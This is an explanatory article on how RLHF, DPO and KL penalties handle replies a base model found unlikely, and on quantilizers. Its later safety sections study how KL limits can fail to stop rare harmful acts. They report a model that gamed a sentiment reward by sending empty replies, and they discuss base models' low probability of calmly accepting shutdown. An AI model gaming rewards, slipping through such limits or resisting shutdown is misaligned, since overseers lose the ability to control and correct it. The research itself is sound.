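# Whether aligned behaviour should rely on tokens the base model considered unlikely

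## What it means for a base model to find a token unlikely

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. To produce a reply, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a special end token. Developers first train the model only to predict the next token, using an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model. They then train it to behave as people want, which includes answering questions, following instructions and declining certain requests.

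This second phase changes the probabilities of tokens. It often raises tokens that the base model already considered likely, but sometimes it raises one that the base model would almost never have produced, and the resulting behaviour then depends on that token. This difference matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because behaviour that relies on such unlikely tokens may be fragile, hard to predict, or poorly connected to what the base model learned. It may also be sound, and for some purposes there may be no other way to get it.

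### From base model to trained model

A base model continues text, whether or not the continuation answers a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. In another of Lambert's examples, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, a trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Both models name Bush, but one visible difference is that the trained model produces the end token right after the answer and the base model does not.

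The second phase usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to predict those replies token by token. The loss is the same as for the base model, except that it leaves out the tokens of the prompt. This training raises the probability of the tokens in those replies, whether the base model assigned them a high or low probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using scores for whole replies. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and developers use those judgments to train a second network, the reward model, to score replies. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens in high-scoring replies more probable. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method later models followed, used roughly 10,000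 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. A newer variant replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains directly on a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. DPO drops both the reward model and the sampling.

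Current models go through several of these stages in a row. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the sequence for Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models. The base model goes through pretraining, a shorter "mid-training" stage and an extension to longer texts. The instruction-following version then gets two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the same models, also covers reinforcement learning that starts directly from the base model. Other 2026 recipes train separate specialists and merge their skills into one final model, though Lambert notes that laboratories are far from unanimous about this. Each stage starts from the probabilities left by the previous one, so a token that was rare in the base model may be common by the time reinforcement learning begins.

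### Three senses of "unlikely"

When people call something unlikely under a base model, they may mean that a token has low probability, that it ranks low among the candidates, or that the complete reply has low probability, and these measures can give very different results.

A token's base probability is the probability the base model assigns to it, given the prompt and the reply so far. Its base rank is its place when all tokens are ordered by base probability, with rank 1 the most likely. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) set up a procedure for measuring both in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a trained model answer a question, always taking its top token. Then, at each position in the reply, they gave the base model the question and the trained model's reply up to that point, and looked up the base rank of the trained model's next token. They called a position unshifted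 if that rank was 1, marginal if it was 2 or 3, and shifted if it was 4 or more.

Across 1,000 examples with a small Llama 2 model and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. Tokens that often shifted included "However", "sorry" and "cannot". Even a small share of shifted tokens can have a large effect, since a single "cannot" near the start can turn an answer into a refusal.

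A token's rank is a poor guide to its probability, because the base model concentrates probability on a few tokens in some places and spreads it over many in others. After "Once upon a", one token may hold nearly all the probability, leaving the token at rank 2 with less than one chance in a thousand. At the start of a story, hundreds of first words are reasonable, and the most likely may have only a 3% chance. The token at rank 2 in the first case is much less likely than even the token at rank 10 in the second. Which measure matters depends on how the software picks tokens. If it always takes the top token, the token at rank 2 never appears. If it samples in proportion to probability, a token's rank doesn't separately affect how often it appears.

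The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of the ones before it, so it shrinks fast as the reply gets longer. If a reply has 200 tokens, each with a base probability of 0.9, then every token is at rank 1, but the whole reply has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 200, about 7 in 10 billion. A one-token reply with a base probability of 0.001 is more than a million times likelier, even though a reader would find it more surprising. A tiny probability for a whole reply is therefore no sign that training had to force the model towards unlikely tokens, because nearly every long reply has one, including those the base model writes by itself.

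Averaging over a reply's length corrects for length but can hide a single very unlikely token. The geometric mean probability per token is 0.9 for the reply above, which correctly makes it look ordinary. If one of its 200 tokens is replaced with a token at 0.001, the mean falls only to 0.87. If that token is the "cannot" that starts a refusal, the behaviour depends on a one-in-a-thousand event that barely changes the average. For behaviour that depends on a few words, the useful quantities are the base model's probabilities for those words, or the relative probability of two complete replies to the same prompt.

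All of these numbers depend on the text that comes before the token. The same word can be nearly certain after one prompt and nearly impossible after another, and the words already written in the reply matter as much as the prompt. Lin and colleagues found that the untuned Llama 2 could write a fluent answer to a question when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The gap between the base and trained models was also widest at the start of a reply and narrowed from there. After about the fifth token, the trained model's choices had an average base rank below 5, and near the end their base probability was close to 1. An unlikely opening can therefore lead to a long stretch of text that is likely under the base model. Lin and colleagues measured this on models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

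The measured probability also depends on the prompt. Trained models receive prompts inside a template, with special tokens that mark where the user's words end and the reply begins. A base model may have seen few or none of these tokens. Lin and colleagues got assistant-like replies from base models without changing their weights, by putting an instruction and three worked examples in the prompt. A reply that is unlikely after a bare question may therefore be likely once the prompt supplies more context, so any reported base probability has to include the prompt used.

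### What training does with a rare reply

A standard form of RLHF includes a term in its objective for distance from an earlier model. At least in theory, this lets us calculate exactly how strongly training must favour a wanted reply that is rare.

That term is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

```
KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )
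```

The sum runs over all possible replies y. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In RLHF, P is the model in training and Q is the reference model, a fixed copy of an earlier version. Lambert points out that the penalty is large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference put little. If a prompt has only two possible replies, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, raising the rarer one to 0.99 produces a divergence of about 6.8 (using natural logarithms). If the reference had given each reply 0.5, raising one to 0.99 would produce a divergence of about 0.64.

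The training objective rewards good replies and charges for the divergence, at a rate β (beta) that the developer sets:

```
maximize   Σ p(y) · r(y)  −  β · KL(p ‖ ref)
```

Here p is the model in training, ref is the reference and r(y) is the reward for reply y. Rafailov and colleagues find the best possible p in a few lines. Write out the KL term and divide everything by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

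```
minimize   Σ p(y) · [ log( p(y) / ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]
```

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β). The fraction then has ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) at the bottom. Those values do not add up to one, so divide them by their sum, Z, and give the resulting distribution the name q. The quantity to minimize becomes

```
KL(p ‖ q) − log Z
```

Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. The optimum is therefore q itself:

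```
p*(y) = ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z
```

When training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, the optimal probability of a response is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward / β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that this optimum is unique and traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory, whose results the literature on language models largely rediscovered.

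For two competing replies, Z cancels, and the odds between them after training equal the old odds times exp(reward gap / β). In the earlier example, the replies had probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, so the old odds against the rare one were 999 to 1. The rare reply needs a reward advantage of β times the natural logarithm of 999, about 6.9β, to become as likely as the other, and about 11.5β to reach 99% probability. The required advantage grows only with the logarithm of these odds, so a reply that is ten times rarer needs only about 2.3β more. A reply that starts at one in a million needs about 13.8β to become equally likely and 18.4β to reach 99%.

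Whether 11.5β is large depends on β and on the scale of the reward. RLHF commonly fixes that scale with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one reply to another is σ(reward gap), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Rafailov and colleagues used a default β of 0.1. With that β, the rare reply reaches a probability of 50% if people prefer it in two of every three comparisons, and 99% if they prefer it in about 76%. For summarization they used 0.5, which raises the required preference rates to about 97% and 99.7%. A mild but steady preference can therefore overcome odds of a thousand to one when the penalty is weak, but people must be almost unanimous when it is strong.

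Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how much the evidence counts. They also show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward reply, however improbable that reply was before training. Real training runs stop well short of this. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares a base model with a version of it trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, on problems from a mathematics competition. The two models' predictions were almost the same at more than 83% of token positions.

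The formula gives the optimum, which training may not reach. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the same optimum and cautions that practical algorithms optimize approximations of the objective. A method that learns from the model's own samples also has to sample the rare reply before it can learn from it, and a reply with probability 0.001 appears about once in a thousand samples. The derivation also requires the reference model to give every reply the new model should produce a nonzero probability, because the formula multiplies that probability and zero would stay zero. Language models meet this requirement in principle, because the function that produces their probabilities never returns exactly zero.

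The reference model in RLHF and DPO is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, so a small divergence from the reference does not prove that a model has stayed close to its base. If fine-tuning has already raised the probability of a reply from 0.001 to 0.5, the KL penalty discourages moves away from 0.5 in either direction, including a return to the base model's 0.001.

DPO comes out of the same formula by solving it for the reward. The reward of a reply equals β · log( p*(y) / ref(y) ) plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. In a comparison of two replies that shared term drops out, and what remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

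```
loss = −log σ( β · log[ p(y_w) / ref(y_w) ] − β · log[ p(y_l) / ref(y_l) ] )
```

DPO training minimizes the average loss over all pairs of a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l. The loss for a pair falls as the ratio of y_w's probability to y_l's rises relative to the same ratio under the reference model. This can happen even if y_w itself does not become more probable.

### The question and four answers

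Suppose two trained models behave equally well on the training prompts. In the first, every token the behaviour depends on already had a fair base probability, given the prompt and the preceding words. In the second, at least one of those tokens had a very low base probability until training raised it. The question is whether the second model is worse in some way that does not show on the training prompts.

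Behaviour that relies on tokens the base model found unlikely could be worse in three respects. It might be brittle, and fail when someone rounds the model's weights to save memory, changes how the software samples tokens or trains the model further. It might be hard to predict, so that good conduct on familiar prompts is weak evidence of good conduct on unfamiliar ones. Or it might make less use of the base model's competence, because the model learned its facts and skills from ordinary text and may draw on them less well in a reply that starts in a way such text seldom does. A behaviour can have one of these problems without the others, so evidence of brittleness under rounding, for instance, does not settle whether the model still reasons well.

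Four positions on the matter recur:

- Developers should keep to what the base model finds likely, selecting and strengthening good behaviour that it already produces with some regularity.
- Developers should train in replies that the base model finds unlikely, because the behaviour they want is often rare in human text and enough training can make it reliable.
- Developers should change the base model first, by adding text to its training data until the wanted behaviour is likely before any later training begins.
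- Base probability is the wrong thing to measure, because reliability depends on the state in which training leaves the model, for example on the margin by which its chosen token beats the nearest rival.

These positions are compatible. Rafailov and colleagues say a coding assistant should favour high-quality code even if such code is rare in its training data, which supports making uncommon outputs more likely, though the base model already has the ability they want to bring out. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) combine two of the positions in *The Persona Selection Model*. They hold that later training mostly elicits and refines a character the base model has already learned to simulate, so they recommend putting good examples of AI conduct into the training data.

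## The case for keeping to what the base model finds likely

A base model learns from trillions of tokens of text, and the training that turns it into an assistant is small by comparison. InstructGPT's three training stages used fewer than 80,000 examples and prompts in total. Later recipes use much more, but the case for staying close to the base model only requires the imbalance to be large. A trained model almost certainly acquired its abilities in chemistry or French grammar during pretraining. Later training can then select the continuations people want from the many the base model might produce. If the base model already gives a good reply one time in twenty, its pretraining data probably contained many similar texts, which also provide precedent for what the model writes next. A reply it would give one time in a billion has no such support, and the base model's earlier behaviour is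 little guide to what will follow.

Zhou and colleagues named this view the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in their 2023 paper *LIMA*. They made a capable assistant by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, and proposed that such training mainly teaches a model which format to use with users. Their evidence was indirect, since a good result after little training doesn't show what the training changed.

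### How much training changes

Lin and colleagues looked for direct evidence with the ranking procedure described earlier, which put 92.2% of the trained Llama 2's tokens among the base model's top three. They also tried Vicuna, made from Llama 2 by supervised fine-tuning alone, and the instruction-following version of Mistral. Across the three pairs, 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted, with a base rank of 4 or worse. (The 92.2% implies 7.8% for Llama 2, so the paper's figures don't quite agree with each other.)

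Most of the shifted tokens affected the manner of a reply, such as "Thank", "Here", "Remember", the number that opens a list, and words used in refusals. Most words that carried facts did not shift. In a reply whose answer was "Chihuahua", the base model ranked the breed's name first, along with most of the words about its size. This fits the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining.

Lin and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that training can do without unlikely tokens. The procedure gives the base model the trained model's words as context, so it measures how well the base model can continue a reply, not whether it would have started one. Suppose training forced a single very rare word at the start of a reply and the next 99 words followed naturally from it. Then 99% of the words would count as unshifted, even though they all depended on the rare one. Lin and colleagues took the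 fact that the shift fades along the reply as further support for the hypothesis, but it would fade in this case too. The words used in refusals, which matter more for safety than "Thank" does, are also among those that shift most.

How far a model moves also depends on how developers train it. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied the same ranking to models they had trained on puzzles built from programming problems. They trained the models with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

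| Training | Rank 1 | Rank 2 or 3 | Rank 4 or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

GRPO shifted far fewer tokens than fine-tuning did, and it improved average scores in reasoning and mathematics by more on both Qwen models in the study. The tokens it shifted tended to be words such as "count" and "sum", while fine-tuning shifted words that echoed the phrasing of the training problems. However, the starting models had already gone through instruction training or distillation, so these ranks measure distance from those models rather than from a base model.

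*Sparse but Critical* made a similar comparison starting from a true base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and again found that supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. Even where reinforcement learning had clearly changed the prediction, the new top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty, and more than 90% of the time under SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe. Only about 5% of these new top tokens had a base-model probability below 0.01 under DAPO, and almost none did under SimpleRL. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found smaller shifts in token rank after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning.

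A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning reinforces replies the model itself wrote, which it mostly found fairly likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning makes it imitate text from elsewhere. But reinforcement learning doesn't have to stay close to what the base model finds likely. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), a method called RLRT made a token with a base probability below 0.001 the top choice more than ten times as often as GRPO did.

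Changing a few tokens can have a large effect. In *Sparse but Critical*, the trained model, SimpleRL, solved 25.5% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 8.2% for the base model. The two models agreed on almost every token, and the whole difference in performance came from the few where they disagreed. When the base model wrote the solutions and the trained model supplied just under 4% of the tokens, the score rose to the trained model's level. When the trained model wrote them and the base model supplied about 5%, the score fell to the base model's level. Most of the replacements were words that a human reader would have accepted in that place.

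Models that reason at length before answering may depart further from their base models than ordinary assistants do. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with much smaller models that had no reasoning training. The share of positions where their top tokens differed fell to about 20% early in the reply, then rose to about 30% and stayed there, whereas for ordinary assistants it had kept falling. Most of the differences were at the start of sentences, in words like "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Within a sentence, the share dropped from about 40% to 15% after a few tokens.

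That comparison leaves out the reasoning model's own base, so the difference in size may explain some of the gap, though not all of it, since a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* and found a much lower figure. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model directly with GRPO, and the trained model and its base preferred different tokens at only about 4% of positions. They counted these in text that the two models had written jointly, which may have lowered the figure.

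### Getting the behaviour without training

If good behaviour is already in the base model, a suitable prompt should bring it out. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed text of 1,011 tokens placed before every question to an untuned model. It describes a helpful and responsible assistant, then gives three example questions with answers in ChatGPT's chatty, well-organised style. One question asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests better ways to deal with the friend.

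GPT-4 graded the replies to 800 ordinary requests and ChatGPT graded the replies to 200 harmful ones, both from 1 to 5. The table shows the average score across six qualities, then the score for safety alone.

| Model | Base, simple template | Base with URIAL | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 2.90 / 1.57 | 4.33 / 4.29 | 4.47 / 5.00 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 3.33 / 1.50 | 4.74 / 4.96 | 4.67 / 5.00 |
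| Mistral, 7B | not tested | 4.63 / 4.92 | 4.44 / 4.75 |

With a simple template, the large Llama 2 mostly complied with harmful requests or answered them badly. With URIAL, it was nearly as safe as the version Meta had fine-tuned. Adding a thousand tokens of context to a bare question therefore changed safe replies from unlikely to likely without changing the weights. For the small Llama 2, five more examples raised the safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but slightly lowered every other score.

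This is good evidence that a base model can behave this way, but weaker evidence of how firmly the behaviour holds. A different context could presumably undo what the prompt achieves, and the harmful requests came from existing collections, not from people trying to defeat this particular prompt. Lin and colleagues expected that coding, mathematics and work as an agent might still need training.

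Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, insert the missing tokens directly. They first found that base and trained models disagree mostly where the base model gives its top token a low probability. When the top token of Llama 2 70B had a probability below 0.1, the trained version ranked a different token first more than 90% of the time. On school mathematics problems, the top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but those positions included over 80% of the disagreements.

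The method therefore tracks the base model's confidence as it writes. When the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold (0.3 or 0.4 in the main experiments), a much smaller trained model supplies the next word, and then the base model continues. The small model contributes about a tenth of the text. The scores below are averages over eleven tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Large base model | Alone | Small trained model alone | Both together | Large trained model |
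|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In one test, the models had to join the last letters of several words. Gemma's large base model got 6.7% right and the small trained model 4.7%, but together they got 86%, more than the large trained model. The task needed both the skill and the habit of setting out an answer properly, and the small model evidently supplied the habit.

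If training mostly acts where the base model spreads its probability over many tokens, it seldom has to overturn a confident prediction, and many "shifted" tokens are less alarming than their ranks suggest. However, Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mainly to mean the ability to follow instructions, and a refusal may have to overturn a confident prediction when a harmful request reads like the opening of an ordinary recipe.

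### Sampling the base model's likeliest replies

A bolder version of the position holds that good replies are not merely available in the base model but tend to be the ones it finds likeliest. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this without training anything. They tried to draw complete replies from a sharpened version of the base model, in which the probability of a reply is proportional to its original probability raised to a power α:

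```
p_sharp(y) ∝ p_base(y)^α        with α = 4
```

A reply that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This differs from sampling at low temperature, which also raises probabilities to a power and rescales them, but does so one token at a time, without accounting for how probability is spread over the possible continuations.

Suppose a reply can begin with A, which leads to one complete reply with a probability of 0.4, or with B, which leads to three complete replies with a probability of 0.2 each. Low-temperature sampling raises the first token's probabilities, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, to a power. With a power of 4, the weights are 0.0256 and 0.1296, so it picks B about 84% of the time. Applying the same power to complete replies gives A a weight of 0.4⁴, or 0.0256, and B a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴, or 0.0048. This method picks A about 84% of the time, because A leads to the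 most likely reply. Karan and Du suggest that this helps in reasoning, where an attractive first step may lead only to several mediocre continuations.

Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution exactly, because that would require summing over every possible reply. Karan and Du approximated it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method. The software drafts some text, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then chooses at random between the old and new versions, with odds that depend on how likely each is under the sharpened distribution, corrected for how likely the drafting procedure is to produce each. Karan and Du extended the reply in blocks of up to 192 tokens and attempted ten rewrites per block. On one set of mathematics problems, this generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

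On that set, called MATH500, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6%. Low temperature raised this to 69.0%, sharpening complete replies to 74.8%, and GRPO to 78.5%. Low temperature, which needs no extra compute, therefore achieved more than three quarters of sharpening's gain. On a programming test, sharpening beat GRPO by 57.3% to 53.7%. The largest gap was on the same programming test with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, where sharpening scored 73.2% and GRPO 13.4%. That gap overstates sharpening's advantage, because GRPO had made the model worse than it started (21.3%). Phi-3.5-mini had also already had instruction training.

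Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried the same sampler with newer models and harder problems. On MATH500 it still improved scores by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, but this was only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME problems it brought no consistent gain. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems with sharpening, 10.0% without it, and 16.7% when it always took the most likely token.

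Part of the gap between the two studies comes from their different baselines. Sharpening in Karan and Du's experiments recovered about 60% to 70% of GRPO's gain on MATH500 for the two Qwen models when the baseline was low-temperature sampling instead of untreated sampling. That is still far more than the other study's 18% to 27%, so the different models and training runs must account for some of the remaining gap.

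The sampler may also have failed to reach its target distribution. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sharpened distribution differs from the original mainly at a few clustered points of high uncertainty, while the algorithm picks the places to rewrite at random and wastes most of its attempts. Long replies make this worse. In the AIME runs, the share of replies with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more replies got stuck in repetition. A better sampler might therefore do better on AIME, so the negative result is clearer evidence against this sampler than against the idea behind it.

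Zhang, Lu and colleagues then let the trained model choose the token wherever the two models' favourites differed, and left the base model to write everything else. This raised the score over four years of AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, against 19.3% for the trained model alone, and so recovered 90.5% of the gain. They broke the result down further:

- Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's habitual first word, recovered 35% of the gain.
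- Using the base model's own top token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, gave a score of 14.7%, so committing firmly to a choice explained only a little of the rest.
- Forcing "Wait" after formula blocks, in imitation of the trained model's habit of checking its work, cut the score to 4.5%.

A word that helps in the right place does harm when a fixed rule inserts it. The base model could complete good solutions once it had the right tokens, and *Sparse but Critical* suggests that most of these tokens were already among its leading candidates, but its probabilities did not single them out. This is consistent with the moderate version of the position but weakens the bold one. Training can often keep to what the base model finds likely, but it needs something other than likelihood to choose among those options.

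### Staying close as a safety measure

Besides the argument from competence, there is a safety argument that applies even where the base model is not especially good at anything. Reward models make mistakes. They learn from comparisons between fairly ordinary replies, so their scores are most reliable for ordinary replies. Some possible texts score very highly even though nobody would want them, and hard optimization will tend to find them. A penalty for moving away from the base model keeps the search among the kinds of text that the reward model can score reliably.

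Korbak, Perez and Buckley give the KL penalty a Bayesian interpretation, with the reference model as the prior. A reply's high score then has to be weighed against how rarely people write such a thing. They also distinguish between choosing which distribution of replies the developer wants and getting a model to approximate it, two questions that reinforcement learning treats as one. On this view, a developer who drops the penalty is aiming for a different distribution.

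How much protection the prior gives depends on β and the range of the rewards. A piece of nonsense 10³⁰ times less likely than a sensible reply needs a reward advantage of 69β to become equally likely. At a β of 0.1 that is only 6.9, and a reward model with no upper limit on its scores could make an error of that size on text unlike anything in its training data. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty guarantees that no reply becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. At a β of 0.1, however, that factor is about 22,000, so an act with a probability of one in a million could reach about 2%.

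Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed a stricter rule in *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer picks at random from the best few percent of what some trusted source would do, rather than choosing the best action it can find. With a base language model as the source, the quantilizer ranks all possible replies by score and collects them from the top until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. If the last reply would overshoot q, the quantilizer counts only as much of that reply's probability as fits. It then samples from the collected replies in proportion to their counted probability.

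The guarantee follows in two steps. The collected probabilities add up to q, so to turn them into a distribution one divides each of them by q. A reply outside the collection has a probability of zero, a reply wholly inside it has base(y)/q, and the last one may have less. So for every reply y,

```
Q(y) ≤ base(y) / q
```

where Q is the quantilizer's distribution. No reply becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was. With q = 0.01, an act that the base model would commit one time in a million can have a probability of at most 0.000001/0.01, which is one in 10,000. The same holds for any group of acts, as one can see by adding up both sides. It also holds for expected harm, however one measures harm, as long as it is never negative. If the base model's replies do a certain amount of harm on average, the quantilizer's do at most 100 times as much. The developer doesn't need a list of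 the dangerous replies or a way to recognise them, which is the main attraction of the idea.

A similar method that is easy to run draws 100 replies from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. A reply can be returned only if it is among the 100, so its chance of being returned is at most 100 times its base probability.

A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee, because it restricts only an average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence from its base model of at most log(1/q), or about 4.6. Another model within the same limit could concentrate nearly all of the change in a single reply, raising its probability from one in a million to about 38%. The quantilizer could raise it to at most 0.01%. Someone concerned about rare catastrophes would therefore want to know the largest increase in any one reply's probability, which reports of average divergence don't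 include.

The quantilizer's guarantee covers only one decision, and the permitted increases in probability multiply across several. If the software quantilized each token with q = 0.5 instead of choosing among complete replies, an act could become 2²⁰ (about a million) times more likely over 20 tokens, and the guarantee would no longer limit one-in-a-million acts. An agent that takes many steps has the same problem. The bound also doesn't prevent bad behaviour that is common in the base model. With q = 0.01, an act that starts at one in 200 could reach 50%. A model trained on the web writes insults and insecure code more often than plans for a catastrophe.

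### Where a limit on distance can fail

Both methods measure distance from a base model, and a base model only imitates people. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this undermines the KL limit. A limit on distance from a trusted person's behaviour would rule out actions that the person would never take. But an imitator learns from a finite record, so it has to assign some probability to actions the record doesn't exclude.

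Their argument treats the imitator as an ideal Bayesian predictor, which mixes many hypotheses about how people behave, each with its own weight:

```
base(y) = w₁·h₁(y) + w₂·h₂(y) + …
```

Every term in the sum is at least zero, so base(y) is at least wᵢ·hᵢ(y) for each hypothesis i. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

```
log( hᵢ(y) / base(y) ) ≤ log( 1 / wᵢ )
```

for every y that hᵢ allows, and therefore KL(hᵢ ‖ base) is at most log(1/wᵢ). The length of the behaviour appears nowhere in this bound. Now take the hypothesis that people act normally until something unprecedented happens, and from then on do some simple thing that happens to earn a very high reward. If its weight is one in a million, a model can follow it exactly for a total divergence of at most 13.8, whether it goes on for ten tokens or ten million.

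This hypothesis makes the same predictions as the sensible ones until the unprecedented event, so more data about ordinary life will not reduce its relative weight. In a complicated world, there is always some unprecedented event that could happen soon, and a capable agent could cause one. The formal version gives simpler hypotheses more weight, so simple behaviour adds especially little to the KL divergence, and blunt ways of maximizing a faulty reward are often simple. The KL limit may therefore permit conduct that no person in the data would have considered.

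Today's language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure in full, but they did look for a mild form of it. They had a language model play a teacher talking to a student and rewarded it for the positive sentiment of the student's messages, with a limit on total divergence from the base model. The model often learned to send empty replies, a simple policy that stayed well within the limit even though hardly any teacher would act that way. This is far from catastrophic, but it shows that a model can learn a strange policy while diverging only modestly over a whole conversation.

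This argument weakens Taylor's cap less than the KL limit, because the cap restricts each reply separately. But the cap is still set relative to the imitator. If the imitator gives a 0.1% chance to an act that a person would never commit, that chance could rise to 10% at q = 0.01. Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they sum up as not doing anything the trusted person *might not* do. The imitator would act only in ways that are reasonably likely under all its leading hypotheses, and would ask a human for help when those hypotheses conflict. In effect, this keeps to likely behaviour more strictly while allowing for uncertainty about what is likely. They offer it as a theoretical alternative, and it would need a model that can keep track of its rival hypotheses and a human available to answer.

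A more basic objection is that a small divergence is useful only because rewards are unreliable and the base model is competent in familiar territory. Where either reason fails, closeness loses its value. The mathematics results in *Sparse but Critical* offer some support for this. DAPO, which had no KL penalty, changed more tokens and promoted unlikely ones more often than SimpleRL did. Starting from the same base model, it reached 44.8% on the 2024 AIME problems, against SimpleRL's 25.5%. The recipes differed in other ways, so the greater freedom to change tokens may not explain the gap. Still, there is less reason to hold a model back when software can check the answer, and no such checker exists for honest or harmless conduct. That makes closeness more valuable for alignment than for mathematics, provided that what the base model finds likely is good, and for some of the conduct people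 want from an AI system it is not.

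## The case for training in replies the base model finds unlikely

A base model's probabilities reflect who wrote its training text and why they wrote it. Very little of that text came from a well-behaved AI assistant, and some of the behaviour people want from one has hardly any human precedent. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being turned off or modified, uncertainty about one's own nature, the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, and ease with having no lasting memory. These traits are uncommon in fiction, and many fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000, are bad role models. A model that predicts this text well should assign a low probability to a reply that calmly accepts shutdown.

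On this view, a reply may have a low probability under the base model only because few people have had reason to write one like it, so the low probability is not a warning sign. Training that always chose among likely replies would leave such a reply out.

### What selection cannot reach

Suppose that all the replies showing a wanted behaviour have a combined base probability of 0.001. The chance that n independent samples include at least one of them is

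```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^n
```

If a suitable reply has a probability of 0.001, a developer who draws 100 replies and keeps the best has less than a 10% chance of drawing a suitable one. Raising that chance to 95% takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 samples. For small probabilities, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the probability, so a one-in-a-million behaviour needs about 3 million. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts a problem as hard for a model if 512 attempts yield practically no success, and a reply with a probability of 0.001 would fail to appear in 512 attempts about 60% of the time.

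Taylor's quantilizer has the same difficulty, because its cap limits good behaviour as well as bad. With q = 0.01, the probability of the wanted behaviour could reach at most 10%. To get it to 99%, the developer would have to lower q to about 0.001, which could also raise the probability of a harmful act from one in a million to about one in 1,000.

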